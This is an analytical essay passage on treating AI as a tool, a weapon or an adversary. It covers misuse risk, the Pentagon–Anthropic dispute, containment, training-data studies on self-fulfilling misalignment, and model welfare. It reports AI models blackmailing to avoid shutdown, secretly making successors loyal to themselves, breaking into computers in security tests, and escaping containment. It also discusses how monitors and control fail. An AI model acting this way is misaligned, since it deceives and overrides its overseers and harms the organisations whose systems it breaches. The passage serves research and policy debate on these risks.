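In late 2025, Generous and colleagues didn't think AI yet allowed small groups to threaten a nation's survival, though they warned that this might soon change. They also describe a rogue AI as a new kind of threat actor that might be impossible to deter. They see no need to choose between the two dangers, and a defender often doesn't have to either, because fixing a server flaw keeps out both a criminal's AI agent and an escaped one. The difference matters more for deterrence, because police can arrest a criminal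 and governments can threaten the state that employs him, but such threats might not deter a rogue AI.

### Power for whoever controls the AI

Solving the control problem wouldn't stop people from misusing AI. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) consider an AGI that is better than humans at virtually every intellectual task and powerful enough to dominate humanity. Such an AGI may take over if it is misaligned, but an aligned one does what its operators want, so they could use it to take over instead, either by force or by manipulating people into accepting them as leaders. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think it plausible that no human could be trusted with that much power.

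Such a system might give its owner the decisive advantage over other countries that motivates the race. It could also remove one of the main obstacles to a dictatorship at home, because an army of AI systems that obeyed every order would not refuse to help someone seize power. Today, that person needs soldiers, police officers and officials, and some of them may refuse. In August 1991, for example, members of a Soviet special forces unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed.

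People who fear an AI takeover can hardly dismiss the danger that someone will use AI as a weapon. If an AI could overpower humanity for its own purposes, its operators could presumably use it to do so for theirs.

An example with invented numbers shows how the risks of misalignment and misuse combine. Suppose a misaligned AGI has a 50 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, and an aligned one has a 20 per cent chance because someone may misuse it. If there is a 40 per cent chance that the AGI will be misaligned, the overall risk is 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 20 = 32 per cent. Safety research that lowers the chance of misalignment to 10 per cent reduces the overall risk to 23 per cent, but even perfect alignment would leave a risk of 20 per cent. If an aligned AGI instead had a 60 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the same research would raise the overall risk from 56 to 59 per cent.

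Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung don't think that alignment has to increase misuse. Whether it does depends partly on whom the AI is aligned with. An AI aligned with its owner may ignore everyone else's interests, but one aligned with everybody whose interests matter morally wouldn't help its owner exploit anyone. It also depends on whether the AI's aims change when its operators' aims do. An AI that keeps the aims its operators had last year is harder to use for a new plot, but it may also oppose them when they change their minds for good reasons.

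### How methods of control can help the malicious

The techniques that companies use to align their models also tend to make them more useful to people with bad intentions. Companies commonly ask people to compare a model's answers, then train it to give the kind they prefer. The usual aim is a model that is helpful, honest and harmless. Helpfulness and honesty are as useful to someone planning a poisoning as they are to a pharmacist, so only the harmlessness training protects against misuse. Users regularly find prompts that get around that training, and anyone who can retrain a model can remove it cheaply. As Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out, a model that nobody had trained to be helpful or honest would arguably be much less dangerous to begin with.

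Another technique, representation engineering, changes a model's internal activity directly. Researchers find the pattern that corresponds to honesty, for example, and strengthen it. The same method can make a model less honest or more inclined to seek power. In constitutional AI, a model provides much of the feedback that people would otherwise give. "Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" acknowledges that this method also makes it easier to train "pernicious systems".

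A similar conflict arises over whether an AI should accept correction. Many safety researchers want systems that let people change their goals, because developers will make mistakes. But a system that accepts any new goal will also accept one from a dictator who has taken over the company. A system that resists misuse, even by its own developers, would be safer in that case, but harder to correct if it was wrong about what counts as misuse.

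Some safety work largely avoids the problem. Robustness research aims to keep a model's behaviour stable on unusual or deliberately misleading input. This makes it harder to trick a model into doing harm, and has no equally direct use for someone who wants to do harm. But if a model has the wrong goals, robustness may preserve them.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung examined only a few techniques, and they admit that applying their findings to AGI is speculative. But it is hard to dispute their basic point that malicious and benevolent operators face the same engineering problem of getting a powerful system to do what they intend.

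### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026, the US Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, disagreed with Anthropic about who should decide what a model may do. This account comes mostly from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. By January 2026, Anthropic's terms for military users allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. The department wanted Claude to be available "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two.

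On 24 February, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. Otherwise, he said, he would designate it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it provide its services without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Anthropic is a danger to national security and the second implies that it is essential. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth designated it a supply chain risk soon afterwards.

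Anthropic had a different reason for each restriction. It thought Claude was not yet a weapon that an operator could rely on for lethal autonomous warfare. It opposed mass surveillance because AI allows kinds of surveillance that lawmakers had not foreseen, which could give the operator too much power.

The department objected to a supplier having any say in military operations. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over them. Emil Michael, the under secretary responsible for the department's research, wrote that the military would have to operate "a black box controlled by a hostile party" and that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a war. Michael was treating the company as the adversary rather than the AI, although his language resembles the adversary framing.

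#### What the courts decided

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, and the courts disagreed about them. In August, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set aside one designation and found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. The evidence showed that once the department was running a model, Anthropic could not access it, change it, shut it down or see what the department asked it. Anthropic could enforce its restrictions only through the contract. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin also noted that, after the designation, officials had discussed working with Anthropic on its new Mythos model.

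In September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's fear of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations. Anthropic said it had no remote off-switch. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority replied that the company shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the department can't keep using old versions forever. The majority also held that the law applies even if a company's motives are good. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the law covered only subversive and deceptive acts, and Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly.

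Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, and the case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicted on 20 November that the court would probably grant the rehearing, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The designation remains in force unless the court reverses the ruling in this case too.

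#### Whose instrument

The department's concern has some merit. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), a statement from a think tank aligned with Trump, argues that armed forces face operational uncertainty if a supplier keeps control over lawful uses of a vital system. Michael said that Anthropic had suggested in a meeting that the department could call the company in real time to ask for an exception. That would be a poor arrangement during a missile attack, and it would leave the decision to executives whom voters didn't choose.

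But allowing "all lawful uses" protects citizens only as well as the law does. A government trying to seize power would probably change the law or ignore it, and an AI that did whatever officials called lawful would help it. A company's veto could be one check on such a government, but legislatures, courts and outside inspectors would be better ones because they answer to someone other than the company's owners.

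Both sides argued mostly about who should give the orders, and less often about whether the model would follow them. At a hearing in May, two of the appeals judges suggested that the unpredictability of AI tools helped to justify Hegseth's decision, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). But other companies' models are unpredictable too. Replacing Anthropic with a supplier that accepted every demand would remove the company's veto, but the new model might still misbehave.

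### Weapons that their owners cannot trust

An AI could be a weapon against its victims even if its operator couldn't rely on it. Governments have used or developed such weapons before. In 1969, President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons, partly because their effects were unpredictable and might be uncontrollable. The Soviet Union signed a treaty banning them in 1972 and then secretly expanded its own programme, even though it faced much the same danger that a disease would spread back to the country that used it.

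Mercenaries can similarly serve as a state's weapon and then become its adversary. In May 2023, the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary army, captured most of what remained of the Ukrainian city of Bakhmut for the Russian government. A month later, its fighters seized a military headquarters in southern Russia and set off for Moscow, in a revolt against the Russian state that lasted about a day.

These cases show that the objection is right that the categories can overlap. They also weaken the argument that the risk of losing control of AI is enough to stop governments from racing to build it, which assumes that governments avoid every weapon they can't control. A government that is about to lose everything may accept that risk. Suppose it has a 10 per cent chance of surviving a war, and it could release an AI that would save it 60 per cent of the time and turn on everyone the other 40 per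 cent. The government might think releasing the AI was its best option, even though doing so would put the rest of the world in terrible danger.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung describe a possible "worst of both worlds", in which an AI is aligned well enough to carry out a single catastrophic order but not well enough to prevent a takeover. A country is therefore not safe from a rival's AI just because the rival lacks control of it.

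The comparisons probably make the operator's position look better than it would be. A pathogen can't plan, and Russia still had a much larger army than Wagner did. If a state had handed most of its military power to AI systems, it might have nothing left to stop them with.

### AI as a general-purpose technology

One can also reject both labels. Nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI has uses throughout the economy. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, reports that critics often use this difference to reject nuclear models for governing AI. Scholars also tend to agree that AI competition as a whole isn't an arms race, though it could include one in military applications.

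Hatz herself defends the comparison. It is still useful to learn that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI, and nuclear history provides terms for describing how the two cases differ.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They regard AI as a tool that people can and should keep under their control, and expect it to take decades to transform the economy, as electricity did. They accept that people will misuse it but doubt that developers can prevent this by training models to refuse, because a request for a persuasive email looks the same whether it is for marketing or fraud. They would put the main defences elsewhere, such as in email filters. The British agency's finding that ordinary security would have stopped nearly all the AI-assisted attacks it had seen supports them on this point.

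This is a good objection to treating AI as a single thing that one country can win or that everyone must fight. But some products of a general technology can be weapons. Chemistry, for example, has produced both fertiliser and nerve gas. A model that summarises medical records is neither a weapon nor an adversary, whereas the agents that attacked Hugging Face were clearly the company's adversaries for a few days.

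The prediction of slow change also applies better to workplaces than to cyberattacks. A hospital may take ten years to reorganise its work around AI, but an agent that breaks into computers doesn't have to wait for its victims to adopt it. Narayanan and Kapoor also leave military AI out of their analysis, so their essay leaves open whether AI will be a decisive weapon.

AI's generality makes both dangers harder to manage. Nixon could renounce biological weapons without giving up much that Americans used, but no government could renounce AI so easily.

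### Where the two dangers call for different policies

Some measures against misuse make a loss of control more likely, and vice versa. The table compares the likely effects of both kinds of measure. A model's weights are the numbers set during its training, and anyone who has them can run the model.

| Measure | Effect on misuse | Effect on loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping research and models secret | Hinders outsiders but hides abuses by insiders | Makes it harder for outsiders to find faults |
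| Training models to obey their operators | Makes them more useful to malicious operators | Reduces the danger, if the training works |
| Publishing a model's weights | Gives more people the means to do harm, but leaves less power with a few companies | Helps independent safety research, but nobody can recall the model |
| Protecting weights from theft | Stops thieves from retraining the model for their own purposes | Makes it harder for the model to copy itself elsewhere |
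| Letting outside experts assess risks | Can reveal weak safeguards | Can reveal faults that developers missed |
| Slowing the race | Allows more time for safeguards | Allows more time for safety research |

The sharpest conflict is over secrecy. A government that mainly fears theft by terrorists or a foreign power will want few people to know how its best models work, while one that mainly fears losing control of its models should want outsiders to examine them, because developers may be wrong about their own systems. OpenAI, for example, let METR investigate the Hugging Face attack.

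Secrecy has a mixed record. Hatz cites Toby Ord's work on the Manhattan Project, whose secrets Soviet spies stole despite tight security. Ord concludes that an AI project shouldn't put off safety work until just before it builds a powerful system, because close rivals would leave little time for it. Hatz also cites Zaidi and Dafoe, who argue that secrecy can damage an organisation's deliberations and the trust that cooperation requires.

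Secrecy also protects only against outsiders. If a company's executives or a president want to misuse the AI, secrecy helps them. Governments could ease the conflict between keeping outsiders out and watching insiders by giving a few independent inspectors full access inside secure buildings. Each inspector could leak secrets, but a project with nobody watching it would be a greater danger at home.

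Securing a model's weights comes closer to serving everyone. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung note that a thief who has the weights is effectively in the developers' position and can use the same techniques to change the model's aims. The incentive to steal is strong, since training a leading model already cost about $100 million in 2024. Even the CIA and the National Security Agency have suffered severe breaches. Measures such as limiting how much data can leave a building would also obstruct a model trying to copy itself out. But security against outsiders may not stop a model that already works inside a company and has its own passwords, so the company would also need controls like those Nadella proposes.

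Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think social and political measures are more likely than technical ones to reduce both dangers. Besides slowing the race, they suggest making developers liable for harm and requiring AI companies to know who their customers are. However, Hatz describes a model by Stafford and colleagues in which safety investments increase the danger because they encourage developers to deploy immature systems sooner.

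### How long control might last

People who hold the adversary framing can accept nearly all of this and reply that it describes only a stage in AI's development. Criminals and governments can direct today's models, but they may not be able to direct much more capable ones. Rendall and colleagues write that a state with superintelligence might rule over all the others, but if the AI escaped control, "it might itself become the hierarch". A dictator who seized power with the help of such a system might not keep that power.

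If this is right, deliberate misuse also has a limit, because nobody can carry out a long and complicated plan through a system that doesn't reliably follow it. The harm would continue, but it would no longer serve the person who started it.

The reply is hard to refute because it predicts that control will fail later, so no amount of successful control now can contradict it. To make it testable, its supporters would have to say what should happen before then. If control weakens as capability grows, a clear prohibition should stop stronger models less often than weaker ones trained the same way. Anthropic's simulated break-ins give a little evidence against this, since two later models did serious harm much less often than Mythos 5. But Anthropic had also changed the training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of capability.

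Researchers could also have people or weaker models supervise stronger ones, and measure how often the supervisors miss forbidden behaviour as the gap in ability widens. A steady rise in the miss rate would support the reply, while a flat rate over several generations of models would count against it. The tests would have to resemble real work closely enough that the models didn't suspect a test and behave differently.

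Criminals already use AI in real attacks, usually with fewer safeguards than a large company has. Investigators who recover the records of these attacks could check whether the AI agents followed the attacker's instructions or began to pursue something else. If agents keep following criminals' instructions as they become more capable, misuse will remain the more urgent problem. If criminals start to lose control of their agents, governments and companies should expect similar trouble with their own.

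## The objection that treating AI as an enemy makes matters worse

Even if criminals and companies began to lose control of their agents, treating AI as an enemy could be the wrong response. Critics fear that describing AI as an enemy in the text that models learn from, or treating it as one in engineering or politics, will help bring about the conflict people expect. Some also object on moral grounds, because AI systems may deserve better treatment.

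### What models learn from text about AI

A language model first learns by predicting large amounts of text, a stage called pretraining. This text includes novels about murderous robots and technical papers on models that deceive their developers. When a company later tells the model that it is an AI assistant, the model may draw on what it has read about how AIs behave. Researchers call any resulting misbehavior self-fulfilling misalignment.

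Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran the first controlled test of this idea in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained four 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, varying only what the training text contained about AI. They trained one model on ordinary web text and another on the same text with most discussion of AI removed. For the other two, they added invented documents, about 1 per cent of the total, in which AI systems faced high-stakes decisions and behaved badly (for one model) or well (for the other).

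The researchers then gave each model 4,174 scenarios with a choice between two actions. In one, the model is designing its successor and can either give it the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the model's own goals. The table gives the share of misaligned choices before any safety training.

| Training text | Scenarios that the added documents covered | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
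| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary, with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary, plus AIs behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary, plus AIs behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Companies normally train a model further to make it helpful and safe, so Tice and colleagues did the same with all four models. The model that had read about well-behaved AIs kept its advantage. When its instructions also told it to be helpful, honest and harmless, it made the misaligned choice 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the ordinary model. But the model that had read about badly behaved AIs also ended up better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away. Adding documents about badly behaved AIs late in pretraining, however, had lasting bad effects.

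These results show that text about AI can affect how a model behaves, but they are a weak argument for keeping quiet about the dangers. The filter removed neutral discussion of AI as well as hostile portrayals, so it is unclear which removal made the difference. The bad documents raised misaligned choices by only six percentage points, and not at all in scenarios they didn't cover, even though they made up one per cent of the pretraining text. That was 5 billion tokens (words or parts of words), or about 50,000 novels of 100,000 tokens each. The good documents often described an AI that considered doing something harmful and decided against it, so they discussed the dangers too.

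Tice and colleagues also varied how the AIs in the documents behaved, not how people treated them. A manual for engineers on guarding against a model differs from a story about a treacherous one, and the experiment doesn't show what a model would learn from the manual.

#### Stories about well-behaved AIs

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, investigated the blackmail tests that Jack Clark had described to Congress. They concluded that Anthropic's safety training at the time consisted mostly of conversations and did not adequately cover models acting on their own with software tools. They think the model treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs do in such stories, probably because it had learnt from science fiction. In a similar test about sabotaging research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much worse when the AI in the scenario had a name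 other than Claude.

To change these expectations, the researchers generated stories in which AIs followed Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Many of the stories described ordinary difficult conversations, and they weren't about blackmail. Training on a large collection of these stories and documents about the constitution reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. In a separate experiment, improvements from documents about the constitution lasted through later reinforcement learning.

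Training Claude on thousands of examples in which an AI resisted a temptation like those in the tests reduced its misbehaviour rate only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the AI in the examples also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to about 3 per cent.

#### Whether this applies to more capable models

Tice and colleagues used models far smaller than the leading ones, trained each model only once and used no reinforcement learning. They tested the models by having them choose between two written answers, which is weak evidence of what an agent would do during a long task. They cite earlier research suggesting that pretraining has more influence on larger models, but nobody knows whether adding good documents would prevent more sophisticated misbehaviour.

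Anthropic's experiments are closer to real use, but they mostly involved its small and medium-sized models, and Kutasov and colleagues have no systematic evidence on how the methods scale. Anthropic says it has used these methods on every production model since Opus 4.5, but later models, including Opus 4.7, still broke into real companies' computers during security tests. Training that rewards finishing a task probably contributed more to those break-ins than science fiction did. Kutasov and colleagues don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewards cheating.

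A very capable model could also infer that people were guarding against it, even if its developers had carefully selected its training data. Hiding the precautions wouldn't work then, so developers would need to give the model a convincing reason for them.

In the meantime, developers can add good documents without asking anyone to stop writing about danger. Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit by adding 500 million tokens of them at the end of pretraining. In every version they tried, the good documents lowered average scores on tests of general ability, by 2 to 4 percentage points.

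### Building an opponent and then restraining it

Engineers could also create an adversary by relying too heavily on restraints. Even Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has called for a moratorium on advanced AI backed by the threat of air strikes, has proposed a non-adversarial principle, under which developers should design an AI so that it never comes into conflict with its operators.

If the AI has an off-switch, for example, its developers should first ask how to make the AI want the switch to work, and only then how to guard it. If it isn't safe to let the AI use the internet, they should try to build one that wouldn't use a connection even if it found one, and still keep it disconnected. Nuclear engineers similarly design a power station so that its core won't melt, and put a strong containment building around it in case it does.

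An AI that wants to escape will search for ways to do it. A plan to contain such an AI works only if the search finds nothing, so the developers would have to think of every method it might try. This gets harder as the AI becomes more intelligent than they are.

OpenAI's test in July 2026 came close to violating the principle, because the impossible tasks gave agents a reason to look for a solution elsewhere and the company relied on isolation to stop them. Anthropic's reruns of its own incidents suggest a possible alternative. When one model could end a failed task without penalty, it gave up every time. The researchers had removed its reason for trying to break in without making it harder to do so.

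Doing this in general is much harder because of instrumental convergence. Even a thorough search for ways to fetch coffee will turn up ways to stay switched on. If developers rule out one of these ways, the AI may find a nearly identical one. Nobody yet knows how to build a highly capable agent that reliably avoids such searches.

The principle doesn't contradict the forecast that badly designed AI would become an adversary, and it allows precautions in case the design fails. It opposes only substituting containment for alignment, which can be tempting. Suppose containment stops 90 per cent of misaligned models from doing serious harm. If a model has a 10 per cent chance of being misaligned, the risk of serious harm is 1 per cent. But if the company trusts its containment so much that it releases a model with a 40 per cent chance, the risk is 4 per cent. A company with no containment would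 face less risk than that if it waited until the chance of misalignment was 2 per cent.

Developers face the greatest temptation to set the alignment problem aside. Satya Nadella did so when he proposed treating models as insider risks. That is reasonable for a company that buys a model and can't change its aims, but the company that trains the model doesn't have that excuse.

### Secrecy, emergency powers and military control

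People usually give governments more power to fight an enemy than to regulate a product. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation*, the policy writer Anton Leicht uses "securitisation" to mean moving decisions about AI from civilian and commercial institutions to national security ones. He wrote the essay in 2025, a week after the proposal for mutual assured AI malfunction appeared.

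Securitisation lets officials dismiss outside experts for not knowing the secret facts, and keep decisions about risk from public scrutiny. It is also hard to reverse, because some companies come to depend on defence contracts and ministries defend their budgets. Leicht adds that securitisation could make AI less safe by turning a commercial race into a military one.

He also thinks predictions of securitisation help to cause it. Leading AI companies could use close government ties to keep out new competitors, defence contractors want the business, and safety advocates hope Republicans who dislike regulation will listen to security arguments. When all of them say the military will soon take charge, others start to plan for it. Leicht saw little sign of such a takeover in early 2025. By 2026, the Pentagon was trying to dictate the terms on which Anthropic supplied its models, and the two sides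 were arguing in open court, but private companies still built the best models.

However, Leicht mostly describes the effects of treating AI as a strategic asset, which is the instrument framing. Fear of losing control is partly a reason for openness.

Security language doesn't always increase state control, either. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes how officials and companies cite the race with China to argue against regulating AI. Senator Ted Cruz, for example, said the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation" and not to burden developers with European-style rules. Fear of a human rival also affects public opinion. In a 2025 Gallup survey of 3,128 American adults, 39 per cent supported developing AI-enabled weapons. According to Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025), support rose to 53 per cent if another country was building them.

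Treating AI as an adversary is more likely to lead to emergency powers than treating it as a tool or weapon. In RAND's Robot Insurgency exercises, participants considered disconnecting infrastructure and asking civilians to destroy machines. If any computer might hold a copy of the AI, a government has a reason to search them all. The government would also struggle to say when the emergency was over, because nobody could show that the last copy was gone. A legislature that grants such powers should therefore make them expire on a set date, even if nobody has proved that the AI is defeated.

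Fear of AI could also lead people to give other people too much power. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines this risk in his essay series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*. Yudkowsky has suggested that saving humanity might take something about as drastic as burning all the world's GPUs, the chips used to train AI, though he says he doesn't advocate this. Carlsmith asks what else someone with that much power could do. He points out that people who condemn an imagined AI for wanting to control everything may want the same control for themselves, because they trust their own values.

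### Whether the choice of metaphor changes policy

LawAI's *AI is Like…*, a review by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, collects 55 ways of describing AI and what each one emphasises to policymakers. Policymakers who see AI as a tool will think about reliability and engineering. Those who see it as an agent will ask about its incentives, and those who see it as a strategic asset like nuclear weapons will worry about races between states. The list doesn't include "enemy", and the closest entries are probably "alien", "demon" and "usurper of human decision-making authority".

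Maas's most relevant historical example is "cyberspace". For more than a decade, the American armed forces described the internet as a domain of conflict, like land, sea, air and space. He argues that this description expanded the military's role in cybersecurity and supported the creation of US Cyber Command. This is plausible, but foreign hackers were also attacking American networks, and the military might have taken on a larger role whatever people called the internet.

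Experiments can test the effect of wording separately from the effect of circumstances. In a 2011 study that Maas cites, people who read a description of crime as a "beast" were more likely to recommend law-and-order policies than people who read a description of it as a "virus". The effect was modest, in that a majority of both groups preferred law and order.

Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, found a similar effect for AI. In a nationally representative online survey, people who read text presenting AI as social progress supported it more than people who read text presenting it as a Pandora's box. The questions covered whether to develop, fund or ban AI, so the result is evidence that framing can change policy views. Pictures of menacing AIs from films made no difference by themselves.

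*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) compared texts that described AI in human terms with versions that avoided them. For example, one version said that nobody understands how models "think", while the other said that nobody understands the mechanisms behind them. Across 815 participants, including a separate group who read articles about catastrophic risks, the human terms made little or no difference to people's views. Reading the articles about risk did make participants think worse of AI's effect on society and reduce their confidence in safety testing. The result for fears about losing control was inconclusive.

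A text's claims about AI therefore seem to matter more than whether it uses human terms. If so, people who expect AI to become dangerous can't avoid alarming readers by choosing milder words. But Hou and colleagues measured only the immediate effect of one reading session, and years of headlines might have a larger effect. None of these experiments compared "enemy" with "tool" or covered secrecy, emergency powers or military control, so the political part of the objection still depends mostly on historical analogy.

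### What people might owe to an AI

Carlsmith also objects that the usual choice between calling AI a tool and calling it a competitor leaves out the possibility that it is a "fellow creature", something strange that deserves curiosity and care. He illustrates the attitude he prefers with a documentary about a filmmaker who dived in a kelp forest every day until a wild octopus trusted him enough to ride on his hand.

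He then gives the counterexample of Timothy Treadwell, who spent thirteen summers among grizzly bears in Alaska and refused to carry bear spray or put an electric fence around his camp. In 2003, a bear killed and ate him and his girlfriend. Carlsmith thinks Treadwell was right to see the bears as fellow creatures, though they didn't return his affection. Treadwell could have held that view and still put up a fence. Soldiers can likewise recognise that their enemies have fears and families, and still have to fight them.

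The economist Robin Hanson makes a harsher criticism, that people who worry about AI fear it mainly because it is different, much as people have feared foreigners. He expects AI systems to resemble people because they will have to fit into human jobs and obey human laws, and he points out that our own descendants may also have values we would find alien. Carlsmith, in *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?*, takes the point about descendants seriously. But he thinks Hanson gives too little support for the claim that AI systems will resemble people, because laws might not restrain systems that held most of the physical power. He also argues that "not all fear is hatred" and that some differences, such as a willingness to kill, justify fear.

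One reader replied to Carlsmith that AI systems won't necessarily see themselves as one side in a conflict with humans, any more than clever people form an alliance against everyone else. This is a good reason not to call AI as a whole the enemy. One model's misbehaviour isn't evidence that another will join it, and people may need some models to help catch others that misbehave.

#### The model welfare dispute

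In October 2026, Anthropic announced a ban on "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" toward its models. According to Business Standard's *Can AI 'feel' pain?* (2026), the ban covers only extreme cases, not ordinary frustration, dark fiction or research. Anthropic says it is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status, that is, whether their interests matter for their own sake.

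Mustafa Suleyman, the head of AI at Microsoft, thinks this approach is dangerous. In *A warning about 'model welfare'* (2026), published three weeks before the ban, he argues that AI systems feel nothing and are "internally hollow". He mainly criticizes Claude's constitution, in which Anthropic tells the model that its moral status is deeply uncertain. He argues that a model that believes it may be conscious and have rights will act as if it were entitled to them, and that controlling it "may well be impossible". TechSpot's *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings* (2026) reported in December on an interview in which he repeated this criticism. EconoTimes' *Microsoft's Suleyman Says Claude Welfare Training Could Make Model Harder to Control* (2026) reports that he said Microsoft would not adopt comparable measures.

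Suleyman wants AI to remain a tool because he fears that it could otherwise become an adversary. His argument relies on the same mechanism as self-fulfilling misalignment, in which a model acts on descriptions of itself in its training text. The best available evidence is mildly against him. Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories that described an AI's inner life and showed it setting healthy boundaries. The models became less likely to blackmail someone to avoid being shut down. But the researchers didn't test the passages about moral status separately, and the models might have behaved even better without them. A fairer test would compare how readily two models accepted shutdown when their training differed only in those passages.

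His argument also applies less to the ban than to the constitution. A rule against needless cruelty by users gives the model no power to refuse correction. A right not to be switched off would give it that power, and so might some of the legal rights that other writers propose to make people safer.

A government can support such a ban without deciding whether the models can suffer, because the ban prevents real harm if they can and only deprives a few users of a pastime if they feel nothing.

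### Precautions without hostility

Supporters of the adversary framing can answer most of these objections by pointing out that a planning assumption doesn't require a hostile attitude. This is correct in theory, but institutions that guard against their own staff have sometimes failed to keep the two separate.

James Angleton, the CIA's head of counterintelligence, spent much of the 1960s looking for a Soviet agent inside the agency. He never found one, but the hunt damaged the careers of loyal officers and hampered the agency's work against the Soviet Union. It began as a precaution, since the Soviets had recruited Western intelligence officers. The hunt did so much harm because Angleton came to treat innocent behaviour as a sign of cunning. People who interpret an AI's good behaviour as proof that it is hiding something risk making the same mistake.

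The FBI made a different mistake in the 1990s, when it focused too heavily on one suspect and neglected precautions against everyone else. While searching for a Russian spy, its investigators settled on an innocent CIA officer, Brian Kelley, who was then suspended for more than a year. The real spy was one of the FBI's own agents, Robert Hanssen. He had repeatedly searched the bureau's case files for his own name to see whether anyone suspected him, and routine checks of the computer logs might have exposed him.

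Precautions cause less resentment when they apply to everybody. American rules require at least two authorised people to be present when anyone has access to a nuclear weapon. Even the most trusted officers must follow the rule, so nobody is being accused. Companies could also apply controls like Nadella's to every AI model from the day they install it, whether or not it has ever misbehaved.

The comparison with staff is less reassuring where developers deceive their models. An employer can explain its rules to an employee and rarely needs to stage a fake crisis to test her. AI developers stage them constantly, because they have few other ways to find out what a model would do. A model that often meets fake emergencies has reason to doubt a real one, and Mythos 5 did some of its worst damage after persuading itself that the real internet was a simulation. Developers can't give up such tests,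 but they could train models to act as though any situation might be real, and explain why.
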